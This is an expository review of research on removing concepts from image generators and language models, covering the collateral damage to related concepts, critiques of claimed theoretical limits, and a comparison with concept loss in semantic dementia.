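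Choosing replacements by hand is slow, so Bui and colleagues developed Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), which searches for them during training. It looks for a mixture of concepts that differs from the target but that the edit would disturb, since a concept the edit disturbs is probably closely related to the target. It then trains the model to draw the mixture when prompted for the target, while keeping the model's response to the mixture unchanged.

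In one test, researchers removed five of ten easily recognized objects at once. The classifier recognized the other five in 97.6 percent of pictures from the original model and 95.6 percent after AGE. With five older methods, the figure was between 49.5 and 79.9 percent. AGE removed the targets slightly less completely than most of those methods did, and they were still recognizable in 4.3 percent of pictures.

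### What the repairs leave behind

These repairs reduce the damage, but none eliminates it for the most closely related concepts. When Bui and colleagues used AGE to remove all 25 of their concepts at once, recognition of similar instruments such as guitars and cellos fell from 98.8 to 80.4 percent, and recognition of similar devices such as laptops and televisions fell from 92.0 to 69.6 percent. The removed concepts were still recognizable in about a third of pictures. An older method that trains the model further left them recognizable in 22 percent, but recognition of the similar instruments fell to 33.4 percent.

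Part of the improvement may therefore come from removing less. CARE has the same trade-off. With γ at 0.05, it changed pictures of Tom Cruise very little, but pictures of Bruce Lee, the target, matched his name almost as well as before. When Mickey Mouse and Snoopy were both targets, CARE at its normal setting removed Mickey Mouse less thoroughly than AdaVD did. MANCE also worked less well on closely related concepts. On photographs of faces, its strongest version stayed within the stricter of two damage limits for 39 of 40 target attributes when the attributes to preserve were those least correlated with the target, but for only 19 of 40 when they were the most correlated.

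The choice of test concepts can also make a method look safer than it is. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) removed single dog breeds and checked whether the model could still draw other breeds. After they removed the Chesapeake Bay retriever, accuracy on other breeds fell from 100 percent to 43 percent with MACE, 61 percent with AdaVD and 79 percent with their own method, NLCE, which reinforces concepts close to the target. When they removed the bluetick instead, the figures were 46, 61 and 76 percent. But NLCE left the retriever recognizable in 16 percent of pictures, while the other two removed it completely.

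Removing Snoopy with AdaVD had seemed to do almost no damage to the concept of Mickey Mouse. The study of two hunting dog breeds used different measures, but those breeds also have far more in common than the two cartoon characters do.

The success of the repairs doesn't rule out overlap between concepts either. CARE requires a list of concepts to keep because the target's direction contains structure shared with those concepts, and redirecting the target to a closely related concept works by leaving that structure in place. Both approaches suit a developer who wants the model to stop drawing one character or breed. They are less suitable if the developer needs to remove the shared structure itself, and a better method wouldn't necessarily help in that case.

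## Whether shared representation causes the damage

Removing a concept does the most harm to concepts that resemble it, but the resemblance alone doesn't show why. In *TOFU* (2024), a language model that lost its knowledge of some invented authors also lost much of its knowledge of other invented authors, and less of its knowledge of real ones. The paper proposed "knowledge entanglement" as the explanation, but its main evidence for entanglement was the damage itself.

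The wording of the test questions can produce a similar pattern. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, removed facts about ten famous people from Llama 3 8B, using questions such as "When was J. K. Rowling born?" The model then got worse at questions about people linked to the targets, and by about the same amount at questions about people in the same profession. But it did worst on questions about unrelated people with the same wording, such as "When was Nelson Mandela born?" This was true of all four removal methods, at similar levels of forgetting. A network may represent the form of a question as well as its subject, so shared representation could still be the cause. But a test that reuses the wording of the questions used for removal will exaggerate the effect of related meaning.

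The removal method also affects whether highly connected facts survive. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored how strongly each target fact was connected to other facts in a model. More connected facts were less likely to survive a method that raises the model's error on the target (correlations of −0.14 to −0.25), but more likely to survive a different method (0.16 to 0.33).

Earlier tests that varied entanglement also varied the data or the method. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) made image classifiers forget different sets of 3,000 images. Every method did worse on sets whose activations were more mixed with those of the remaining images. But the sets contained different images, some more unusual than others, which could also have made them harder to forget. Wang and colleagues found that damage in Stable Diffusion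 rises with a coefficient of overlap, but this comparison has the same problem because it is between different target concepts. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) added a training term that pushes the target's activations away from the others. This improved removal, but the change in method could have helped for reasons other than reduced entanglement.

### Six models with different degrees of separation

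Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and the removal methods the same and changed the model. They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. In every layer, they reserved a small group of weights for biology: 1 of the 32 attention heads, which move information between words, and 64 of the 4,096 neurons. They then used selective gradient masking to treat the training articles in three ways.

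| Training text | Reserved biology weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | In use, training adjusts them | In use, training leaves them alone |
| A random 10 percent of other articles | Switched off | In use, training adjusts them |
| The remaining 90 percent | In use, training adjusts them | In use, training adjusts them |

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed this technique in *Beyond Data Filtering* to delete biology by setting the reserved weights to zero after training. Wybitul and colleagues left the weights in place because they only wanted models that kept biology separate to different degrees. The models used masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the training steps, and ordinary training before that.

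To check the separation, they took 1,024 passages from the test sets for each pair of subject areas and averaged each passage's activations in the last layer. They scaled each average to length 1, so that each subject area became a cloud of points. The Variance Entanglement Score, which comes from Zhao and colleagues, compares the spread within the clouds with the distance between them:

(spread of cloud 1 + spread of cloud 2) / (average squared distance of the two cloud means from the overall mean)

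A cloud's spread is the average squared distance of its points from their mean. Suppose that on a line, biology passages are at 4 and 6 and history passages are at −1 and 1. Each cloud has a spread of 1. The cloud means, 5 and 0, are each 2.5 from the overall mean, so the score is 2 / 6.25, or 0.32. If the biology passages move to 1 and 3, the score rises to 2.

The other two measures compare more than means and spreads. Maximum mean discrepancy uses a measure of similarity that is lower for points farther apart. It adds the average similarity within one cloud to the average within the other, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the clouds. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto random lines, pairs their points in order along each line, and averages the squared distances between paired points.

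On all three measures, more masking separated biology further from other subjects, with the largest jump between 40 and 60 percent. As a control, Wybitul and colleagues compared two groups that the masking had treated alike: articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and articles on subjects further from biology. These groups also separated, but only a quarter to a third as much.

### What separation did to the damage

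Wybitul and colleagues then used three methods to try to remove biology from all six models. Weighted gradient ascent, a version of the simplest unlearning method, mainly raises the error for biology words the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularization trains only on the non-biology text while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values, so the model gradually loses whatever the training doesn't maintain. RMU scrambles the activations for biology text.

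The models started with different error levels, so Wybitul and colleagues measured each model's change from its own starting point. They ran each method with four to six settings, five times each, and compared the best trade-offs where error on biology had risen by 0.4. With an increase of that size, the probability a model gives to the correct next word or word fragment typically falls by about a third.

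At that level of forgetting, the least separated model lost about 4 times as much on the retain set as the most separated models under gradient ascent and RMU, and 1.3 times as much under weight divergence. The gradient ascent result is the most convincing because the damage closely followed the measured separation. The models fell into two groups by damage, the three with at least 60 percent masking and the three with less, and separation jumped between the same two groups.

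The other results are less certain. Under weight divergence, the error bars overlapped. Under RMU, the model with 20 percent masking did about as well as the most separated models, although its activations were hardly more separated than those of the model without masking. RMU also did so little damage to retained text that a fourfold difference is small in absolute terms. There was only one model at each level of masking, so the five repetitions of each removal don't show how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

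Medicine, chemistry and the environment are the better test of harm to neighbors, and no method could use articles on these subjects to protect them. Gradient ascent again did about a quarter as much damage in the most separated models. Weight divergence produced the same ordering, but its error bars overlapped, and RMU produced no clear ordering. The effect on close neighbors is therefore clear for only one of the three methods, and the models tested were far smaller than commercial ones.

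### What else the masking changes

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone. Masking also concentrates biology in a small set of weights. When Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories with weights reserved for Spanish, Spanish text mostly changed those weights even with the masking turned off. If biology behaves the same way, gradient ascent on biology text will mostly change the biology weights. Separate storage is also a kind of disentanglement, but not one that the three measures of activations capture. It might explain why weight divergence, which never trains on biology text, benefited least.

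The models had also been trained without their biology weights on 10 percent of the other articles. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) used a related form of masking to confine memorized stories to reserved neurons. As training went on, switching off those neurons increasingly harmed predictions on new stories, because the other neurons had come to depend on them. Training without the biology weights should prevent this dependence, but it may also make a model resistant to damage in those weights, whether or not its activations for biology are separate.

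Masking also makes a model slightly worse in general. Shilov and colleagues found that full masking had the same effect on general text as about 5 percent less training. That is probably too small to explain a fourfold difference in damage, but either separate storage or practice without the biology weights could plausibly explain it. Because the data and methods were the same, the experiment is good evidence that a model's internal organization affects the damage. It is weaker evidence that the distance between activations is what matters.

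### How editing one fact distorts a shared structure

In an earlier paper, *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to the shared structure itself during knowledge editing, which replaces a fact instead of removing it. They made up 2,048 entities and arranged them in three circles, each in a different random order. Each fact stated which entity was one to four places clockwise or counterclockwise from another. A small network trained on sequences of these facts arranged its activations in rings that matched the circles. It also answered questions that were not in its training data, such as those that combine two steps around a circle.

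Nishi and colleagues then used ROME, a method that calculates a change to the weights, to insert false facts. If the correct neighbor of an entity was number 5 in the circle, for example, an edit at distance 1 replaced it with number 6 and an edit at distance 2 with number 7. They measured the distortion with

R = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖

D is the table of distances between the representations of all pairs of entities before the edit, and D′ is the same table afterwards. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For example, if three entities are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the distances between them are 1, 1 and 2. If the last one moves to 3, the distances become 1, 2 and 3, and R is √2 / √6, or about 0.58.

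The next table gives the average results for facts about a circle that ROME was supposed to protect.

| Distance of the edit | Distortion (R) | Fall in correct answers, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 20.8 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 25.3 | 75.5 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 75.4 |

Edits that moved a fact further did more damage, though most of the increase came between distances 1 and 2. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. Across these corrections, distortion accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in how much accuracy fell. Nishi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they edited facts about the order of the months in Llama 3 8B. The further the edits shifted the months, the more they deformed the ring that the months form in the model's activations, and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

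Nishi and colleagues consider this compelling evidence that distortion causes the loss of accuracy, but they don't claim a formal proof. A more distant edit may require a larger change to the weights, which could both distort the ring and lower accuracy without one causing the other. They also varied the edit but not the model, so the study doesn't separate the effect of shared structure from that of the editing method, which Wybitul and colleagues tried to do. ROME distorted all three circles about equally, even though their orders were unrelated. This fits the idea that damage spreads through shared entities, but every fact in this network was about the same 2,048 entities, so there were no facts about other entities for comparison.

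### Repairing the neighbors afterwards

If shared representation made the damage inevitable, restoring the related concepts would always restore the removed one too. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the related concepts can be restored alone. Its main experiment used a network that sorts pictures into 20 broad categories, such as fish. The goal was to make the network stop recognizing aquarium fish as fish but keep recognizing four other kinds of fish as fish.

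The method first raises the error on aquarium fish while holding constant the error on the 95 kinds of picture outside the fish category. This step leaves out the other fish by design, and the network's accuracy on them fell from 100 percent to 0.1 percent on the training pictures.

The method then repairs the other fish by gradient projection. A gradient is the list of weight changes that would raise an error fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g be the gradient for the other fish. The repair removes the part of g that would also change the average error on aquarium fish or on unrelated pictures, and uses only the rest:

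new weights = old weights − η (g − projection of g)

Here η is the step size. The arithmetic is the same as for deleting a direction from an activation, but it applies to changes in the weights. If g is (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient for aquarium fish is (1, 0), the repair uses (0, 0.6). A small enough step always reduces the error on the other fish, unless g lies entirely within the directions the repair has to avoid.

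Projection alone let part of the target return. The network recognized 19 percent of the training pictures again, but the average error on aquarium fish stayed the same because a few very large errors offset many small ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalized changes in the distribution of errors. They measured each change by sorting the errors before and after it, pairing them in order, and taking the square root of the average squared difference. If the errors on two pictures go from 5 and 5 to 0 and 10, the average doesn't change, but this measure is 5.

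With the penalty, the network recognized none of the aquarium fish in its training pictures and 98 percent of the other fish. On new pictures, the removal reduced its recognition of aquarium fish from 90 percent to 2 percent and of other fish from 80 percent to 78 percent. DELETE, an existing method, removed aquarium fish just as thoroughly, but the network then recognized only 3 percent of the other fish.

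The repair is strong evidence that shared representation doesn't make such damage inevitable. It doesn't show that the representations were separate all along, because the network was trained on thousands of labeled pictures of the other fish during the repair and may have relearned them. The network may also have needed little relearning. *Unlearning Isn’t Deletion* (2025) reports that performance can collapse while the underlying features stay largely intact.

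Two other results suggest that aquarium fish and other fish do share structure. Plain gradient ascent, which includes no protection for other concepts, lowered recognition of aquarium fish by 29 percentage points, of other fish by 27, and of unrelated pictures by only 9. And when Cheng and colleagues left out the penalty, recognition of aquarium fish partly recovered along with recognition of the other fish. However, both groups had the same label, "fish", so some of the sharing may be in the network's final step rather than in how it represents the animals.

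Shared structure therefore seems to determine which concepts are at risk, while how much of the damage remains depends on the method. The fish experiment also removed something narrower than the general concept of a fish. A network that Cheng and colleagues trained from scratch without any aquarium fish still classified 38 percent of them as fish, because it had learned about fish from the other kinds. Reducing that figure to zero means teaching the network an exception, which can leave the general concept intact.

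The repair worked less well on a harder task with photographs of celebrities. The target, a subgroup of one category, differed from the neighbors only in age and whether the person wore glasses. On new photographs, accuracy on the neighbors ended at 75 percent, down from 90, and the network still classified 25 percent of the target group as before.

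## Whether some damage is unavoidable

Cheng and colleagues' repair restored most of the damaged fish concepts without bringing back the target. Wang and colleagues argue that no repair can restore everything. They offer a proof that when a target's activations overlap with those of other concepts, any method that removes the target thoroughly must disturb the others. The proof has gaps, and their experiments support the weaker conclusion that the more thoroughly existing methods remove a target, the less well they preserve other concepts.

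### The theorem

The theorem is about image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Wang and colleagues pick one layer and one step, and average a prompt's activations there over all positions in the picture. A concept's activation region is the set of these averages for all prompts whose pictures contain the concept. They then widen every region to include all points within a distance ρ of it.

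The theorem relates four numbers:

- κ, the overlap coefficient, is the share of the target's widened region that also lies in the widened region of some other concept.
- ε is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target after the removal.
- γ, the preservation error, is the average distance by which the removal moves the activations of prompts for other concepts.
- L limits how fast pictures can change with activations. If two activations are a distance d apart, their probabilities of producing a given concept differ by at most L × d.

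The result is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Perfect removal means ε = 0, and perfect preservation means γ = 0. If κ is above zero, the inequality rules out having both.

The proof starts from a prompt that always drew a horse before the removal and now does so with probability at most ε. The probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε, so the activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε) / L. The proof assumes that at least a share κ of all prompts for other concepts also have activations in the overlap, and that the removal moves these activations just as far. The average movement across all prompts for other concepts is then at least κ(1 − ε) / L, even if the activations outside the overlap don't move at all.

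For Stable Diffusion v1.4, Wang and colleagues estimate L at 0.174 and κ for "horse" at 0.81. If ε is 0.05, every horse prompt has to move by at least 0.95 / 0.174, or 5.5 units, and prompts for other concepts have to move by an average of at least 0.81 times that, or 4.4 units. For "castle", whose κ is 0.27, the minimum average is 1.5 units.

### Whether every target activation has to move

The proof compares the original model with the edited one and assumes that L holds across both. A prompt with the same activation in both models would then have to produce a horse equally often in both. But a developer can remove horses by editing only the layers after the measured one, or only the later steps. This leaves the measured activation unchanged, so no value of L satisfies the assumption. A filter that discards finished pictures of horses has the same effect.

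Wang and colleagues acknowledge that L has to account for the whole network and that the theorem covers only methods that move the target's activations. But they estimated L only within the original model, where all prompts go through the same later layers.

Some horse prompts also need to move less than the proof requires. The horse region includes any prompt whose picture contains a horse, but the proof assumes they all produce one every time. If a prompt produces a horse 60 percent of the time, reducing this to 5 percent takes a move of 0.55 / 0.174, or 3.2 units, instead of 5.5.

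These objections limit the theorem's scope more than its relevance to current methods. The six methods that Wang and colleagues measured moved activations for horse prompts by about 6 to 16 units on average. TRUST, which retrains only the neurons most closely tied to the target, moved activations by 15.8 units for horse prompts, 8.8 for related animals, and 3.1 for castles and cars.

### Whether the neighbors have to move too

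A more serious problem is the assumption that an edit moves the activation of a donkey prompt in the overlap as far as that of a horse prompt. The edited network computes its activations from the prompt, not from the old activation. Two prompts with the same average activation can differ in their words, or in their activations in earlier layers and at individual positions in the picture. Any of these differences can allow an edit to move one prompt's activation without moving the other's.

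The theorem's premises also allow little true overlap. If L is 0.174, a prompt that always produces a horse and one that never does must be at least 1 / 0.174, or about 5.7, units apart. A donkey prompt that never produces a horse therefore can't share a point with a prompt that always does, and the two can overlap only because of the margin ρ.

That margin is wide. To estimate κ, Wang and colleagues set ρ to the median distance between two activations of the target. Suppose horses are spread evenly from 0 to 10 on a line and donkeys from 10.5 to 20.5. The median distance between two horses is 2.9, so every horse above 7.6 is within that distance of a donkey and counts as overlapping. The estimate of κ is therefore 0.24, even though a cut at 10.25 separates the two animals perfectly.

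In the appendix, Wang and colleagues extend the required movement from the horse region to its margin "by continuity", but continuity only rules out sudden jumps. The movement can still shrink from 5.5 units at a horse to zero at a donkey 5.7 units away.

The proof doesn't rule out an edit that removes horses without affecting donkeys. Suppose the edited model treats every prompt that would have drawn a horse as a request for a donkey, and treats donkey prompts as before. Then the model never draws a horse, and prompts that always drew one move by at least 5.7 units, but donkey prompts don't move at all. Bui and colleagues' most successful replacements worked similarly, by redirecting a dog breed to a close relative. Whether training can find such an edit for every prompt is an empirical question.

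### A share of the wrong region

Even if everything in the overlap had to move, the average damage would depend on the share of other concepts' prompts that lie in the overlap. Multiplying by κ would therefore be wrong, because κ is the overlap's share of the target's region. Suppose the horse region has a volume of 10, of which 8 lies in the overlap, and the regions of all other concepts have a combined volume of 1,000. Then κ is 0.8, but if the other prompts are spread evenly, only 0.8 percent of them lie in the overlap.

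To justify this step, Wang and colleagues add an assumption in the appendix that other prompts fall in the overlap in proportion to its share of the space those prompts occupy. That share would be 0.8 percent in this example, but they use κ in the formula instead. Replacing κ with 0.8 percent, the minimum average movement falls to 0.04 units, about a hundredth of the minimum given by the theorem.

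Their measurements also fit poorly with the larger figure. STEREO, a method designed to resist attempts to bring the target back, left a horse in 7.5 percent of pictures from prompts that hinted at one. If ε is 0.075, the theorem requires an average movement of 4.3 units. STEREO moved castle and car prompts by 2.1 units, and pony, donkey and deer prompts by 9.0. If most prompts moved as little as castle and car prompts, the average could reach 4.3 only if about a third of everything the model can draw moved as much as the pony prompts. The measurements don't strictly contradict the theorem, because ε refers to the worst prompt, which may produce a horse more than 7.5 percent of the time.

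The proof shows only that if an edit can't distinguish some donkey prompts from horse prompts, it will damage the model's outputs for those donkey prompts. It doesn't show that such prompts exist, or that κ measures how many there are.

### Thirteen methods and five targets

The experiments matter regardless of the proof. Wang and colleagues used 13 methods to remove castle, cat, horse, bear and dog from Stable Diffusion v1.4, one at a time. A classifier then labeled each picture the modified model generated with one of 65 concepts. For prompts that named the removed concept, the erasure score is the percentage of pictures that the classifier did not label as that concept. The preservation score is the rate at which the classifier recognized neighboring concepts, as a percentage of the rate before the removal.

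No method averaged both above 90 on erasure and above 80 on preservation. TRUST came closest, with 94 on erasure and 76 on preservation. UCE, which computes the new weights from a formula, had the best preservation score, 89, but scored only 81 on erasure.

The table lists erasure, then preservation, for four of the methods. AdvUnlearn, like STEREO, trains against attempts to recover the target. ESD retrains the model to steer away from the target's name, and SEOT changes how the model represents the prompt.

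| Target | κ | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | ESD | SEOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 100 / 32 | 100 / 83 | 88 / 83 | 98 / 98 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 93 / 28 | 100 / 72 | 66 / 87 | 72 / 82 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 100 / 15 | 98 / 71 | 80 / 81 | 82 / 97 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 100 / 14 | 99 / 67 | 95 / 58 | 94 / 64 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 100 / 2 | 96 / 63 | 75 / 94 | 68 / 84 |

STEREO's preservation score fell steadily as κ rose, from 31.96 for castle to 1.81 for dog. AdvUnlearn's score also fell, but far less. The scores for ESD and SEOT did not follow this pattern, partly because these methods removed some targets much less completely than others.

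Some neighbors belong to the target category, like the mares in the horse experiment, and their share differs between targets, which weakens the link between κ and damage. All five neighbors of "dog" are dogs, such as puppies and beagles, so STEREO's 1.81 is nearly what complete removal requires. Four of the five neighbors of "bear" are bears, but only one neighbor of "cat", the kitten, is a house cat. Neighbors within the target category also affect the estimate of κ. Mares alone overlap with 78 percent of the horse samples, and adding the other six neighbors raises this only to 81 percent. Donkeys alone overlap with 41 percent.

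Five additional targets allow a fairer comparison, because nearly all of their neighbors belong to the target category, such as cobras for "snake" and sedans for "car". Across these targets, κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83, but average preservation over four methods fell only from 65 to 59. Erasure also varied (with ESD, from 98 for snakes to 40 for trees), so even this small trend is uncertain.

Wang and colleagues also tested the inequality by measuring how far STEREO moved the activations of neighbors. Castle's neighbors moved 76 units on average, and those of the four animals moved between 233 and 257. From these distances and κ, they calculated the L that would make the two sides of the inequality equal. The five values differed by only 8 percent, as the theorem predicts for a method that does the least possible damage.

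But they took κ from a middle layer and the distances from a later one, although the theorem requires both to come from the same layer. At the later layer, κ is 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat. Recalculating L with the later layer's κ gives values from 0.0015 to 0.0050, a more than threefold difference.

### Other steps and other models

The overlap also depends on the step at which it is measured. For castle, κ is 0.27 at step 25 of 50 but 0.77 at step 10, the same as for cat at step 25. The order of the targets changes little between steps, so κ may still be useful for ranking them. But castle has no single overlap value from which to calculate a minimum level of damage.

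Wang and colleagues also tested ESD on two newer image generators. In SDXL, it scored 99 on erasure and 91 on preservation for cat (κ = 0.65), 91 and 85 for castle (κ = 0.72), and 77 and 77 for dog (κ = 0.92). Preservation again fell as κ rose, but cat and castle both passed the thresholds of 90 for erasure and 80 for preservation. In the older model's results for individual targets, no target with a κ of 0.52 or more had passed both. The older results therefore show what some methods achieved in one model, not a general limit on removal.

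The damage was worse in FLUX, which combines text and image information differently. For dog, cat and castle, ESD scored between 78 and 85 on erasure but only 36 to 41 on preservation. Unrelated concepts kept 95 to 99 percent of their original recognition rate, so the damage was concentrated on neighbors. These results confirm the general pattern, but they can't be used to test the role of κ because the closest available estimate of overlap was nearly 1 for every target, and even for airplanes and teapots.

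### A jockey at the racetrack

A removed concept can reappear even when the prompt doesn't name it. A prompt for "a jockey at the racetrack" usually produces a horse, because most training pictures of jockeys and racetracks contain one. Wang and colleagues collected associated words like these from picture captions and used them to write prompts that left out the concept's name. The original model drew a horse for 75.5 percent of the horse prompts.

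Results on these prompts link incomplete removal to less collateral damage. A method that reacts only to the word "horse" can spare donkeys, but the model will still draw a horse when a prompt implies one by mentioning a jockey. To prevent that, the method has to act on what the model associates with saddles, stables and fields, and donkeys share many of those associations. After SEOT, 38.5 percent of the indirect prompts still produced a horse and the preservation score was 97, compared with 7.5 percent and 15 after STEREO. Across the seven methods with published scores for each main target, those that left more horses in the indirect test generally preserved related concepts better (a rank correlation of 0.93).

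For cats, however, AdvUnlearn removed the concept more completely than STEREO and preserved related concepts better. The original model drew a cat for 96 percent of the indirect prompts. AdvUnlearn reduced this to zero with a preservation score of 72, while STEREO reduced it to 7 percent with a score of 28. Most of STEREO's damage to related concepts was therefore avoidable.

SEOT's excellent scores for castle are less impressive by the same test. Only 9.5 percent of the indirect castle prompts produced a castle before the removal, and 6.5 percent still did afterward, so SEOT had mostly stopped the model from responding to the word "castle".

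### How much information has to go

A different approach is to ask how much information any edit must delete, regardless of where the activations lie. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as an edit after which the new representation Z reveals nothing at all about the concept A, even to a nonlinear classifier. LEACE only guarantees this for linear classifiers. If X is the original representation, the limit is

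I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is the number of bits that Z reveals about X. The right side is the number of bits in X that remain unknown to someone who knows A.

Suppose the inputs are brown horses, gray horses, brown donkeys and gray donkeys, all equally common. X then contains two bits, one for the animal and one for the color. An edit that gives brown animals one representation and gray animals another deletes the animal bit and keeps the color bit, which is the most the limit allows. If later layers treat both representations as donkeys, the model can no longer handle horses but can still handle brown and gray donkeys.

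The proof uses a standard identity:

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A) − I(Z; A | X)

The first term on the right is zero because the erasure is perfect. The last is zero because the edit uses only X, so Z contains no information about A that X doesn't. The middle term is at most H(X | A), the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* assumes that there are finitely many representations and that each belongs to only one value of the concept. Horses and donkeys, for example, never share a representation, whereas Wang and colleagues' theorem relies on such overlap. Under the paper's assumptions, the only unavoidable loss is the information about the concept itself, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no concept.

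Reaching the limit is easy when the two groups have matching distributions, as when half of the horses and half of the donkeys are brown. If 90 percent of horses are brown, an edit that always gives the same output for the same input can't reach it. An edit that chooses at random can. It could use three codes, 50, 40 and 10 percent of the time:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| Brown horse | Code 1 or 2 |
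| Gray horse | Code 3 |
| Brown donkey | Code 1 |
| Gray donkey | Code 2 or 3 |

Each code occurs equally often for horses and donkeys, so the code reveals nothing about the animal. Someone who knows both the animal and the code can work out the color. But code 2 alone could mean a brown horse or a gray donkey, so a later layer that receives only the code can no longer determine the color reliably. The limit therefore measures how much information survives, not whether the network can still use it for a neighboring concept.

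### A claim that only total erasure works

In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that harmful and harmless concepts in language models lie on entangled curved surfaces, so no edit can remove one without distorting the other. In their theorem, they assume only that the activations carry some information about the concept, and they conclude that any perfect erasure distorts the activations more than replacing every one of them with the same average, which would delete all the information they carry.

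Removing one concept does not always damage another. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for a horse and −1 for a donkey, the second is 1 for brown and −1 for gray, and all four combinations are equally common. Setting the first coordinate to zero removes all information about the animal and keeps the color, with a mean squared change of 1. Replacing every activation with the average, (0, 0), also removes the color and gives a mean squared change of 2.

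The mistake in the proof is the step where Yang and colleagues argue that if an edited activation is independent of the concept, it must be constant among all inputs with the same concept value. Independence only requires the edited activations to have the same distribution in each group. In the example, they differ between brown and gray horses, and in the same way between brown and gray donkeys.

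The experiments by Yang and colleagues provide evidence that simple edits to activations can miss part of a concept. Two methods that make such edits, ReFT and LoFiT, often failed to stop a model from answering disguised harmful requests. When the researchers plotted the activations, the boundary between those requests and harmless ones was curved. The experiments don't show that removing a concept completely must destroy other concepts.

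### When the loss is forced

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, identify conditions under which removing a concept preserves all other information. They assume that a representation combines the concept with other information and that the two are statistically independent. One network removes the concept from the representation, and a second tries to reconstruct the original from the edited version and the concept. If the reconstruction is perfect and the edited version is independent of the concept, then the edit has kept all the other information. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such an edit.

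Simai and colleagues add that perfect erasure and perfect preservation can conflict when the concept is correlated with the other information. In one set of biographies that Holstege and colleagues used, 90 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women were professors. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and a program must guess who is a professor, but its guesses can't depend on gender. If it guesses "professor" for half of the men, it must do so for half of the women. At best, it guesses correctly for 60 percent of each group, and no other proportion gives a better average. This limit applies to every method, however the network stores its concepts. But perfect erasure, like LEACE's standard, is stricter than many removals need.

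The damage also depends on the model. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, removed gender from four language models' activations for biographies and tracked how well a classifier could still identify the person's profession. The classifier's performance fell less for the more capable Llama and DeepSeek models than for BERT and GPT-2. When the method could use the profession labels, DeepSeek's activations lost little information about profession even after gender was almost completely erased. Akbari and colleagues concluded that such losses may reflect what a particular model has learned rather than a necessary link between the concepts in the world.

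A better method can reduce the loss further. Obliviator edited BERT's activations until a classifier could guess gender only about 56 percent of the time, close to chance. The profession was then recognizable in about 56 percent of cases, or 61 percent when Obliviator used the profession labels. Simai and colleagues reached about 74 percent at the same level of erasure without those labels. At least 13 points of Obliviator's loss were therefore avoidable.

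## What brain damage shows about losing one concept at a time

People can also lose concepts through disease or injury. If a patient lost one concept but kept related ones, that would suggest that the brain, at least, stores them separately. Patients do lose some concepts before related ones, but the concepts they lose first are usually unfamiliar or atypical. In other cases, patients lose a whole group of concepts together.

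### The order of loss in semantic dementia

Semantic dementia is a rare disease that gradually destroys tissue at the front of both temporal lobes. People with the disease lose knowledge of all kinds of things, whether they see a picture or a word. Until late in the disease, most can still reason, speak grammatically and remember recent events.

*Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* (Rogers, Patterson and colleagues, 2015) reports that patients lose knowledge in a fairly regular order. They remember familiar things longer than unfamiliar ones, and typical members of a category longer than atypical ones. A patient may still know something about horses but very little about buffalo, or remember that a camel has a mouth but not that it has a hump. Patients also lose fine distinctions before broad ones, so someone who no longer recognizes a robin may still call it a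 bird or an animal.

Typical things also tend to be familiar, so Rogers and colleagues designed a test with 86 items to separate the effects of typicality and familiarity. It included 16 sets of three items that were equally familiar but differed in typicality, and 22 pairs, such as cheddar and brie, in which one item was more familiar. They tested 15 people with semantic dementia, 10 people who had trouble with meaning after a stroke, and 12 healthy people.

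Typicality mattered even when items were equally familiar. When naming photographs, people with semantic dementia did better on typical items, while healthy people did better on atypical ones. Many of the patients' wrong answers were too general, such as "dog" for a Dalmatian. In another task, the patients sorted animals into land, water and air creatures, and plants and manufactured objects into similar groups. They sorted 91 percent of the more typical items correctly but only 64 percent of the least typical, compared with 98 percent for healthy people. These figures leave out items that healthy people disagreed about, such as penguins.

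The patients also had to match a word such as "cheetah" to one of seven pictures. The other six showed different cats, other mammals, other animals or things that weren't animals. The less the alternatives resembled the cheetah, the more often patients chose correctly. Whether a patient seems to have lost "cheetah" therefore depends on what they have to distinguish it from.

Patients with semantic dementia seem to lose knowledge itself, not just access to it. They tend to fail on the same items in different tests, and hints don't help them much. The stroke patients were less consistent and benefited more from hints, which suggests that they still had the knowledge but couldn't use it reliably.

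Drawings make the gradual loss visible. In *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations* (Anand, Patterson and colleagues, 2024), 19 people with semantic dementia drew animals, and in some cases objects, after hearing only the name. Three of them drew again as the disease progressed. One person's duck had two legs at first and four a year later. Another's horse lost its mane within a year and its tail within two, and by then it looked much like the same person's drawing of a cat. The four wings on one patient's plane looked just like the legs on the same patient's tiger.

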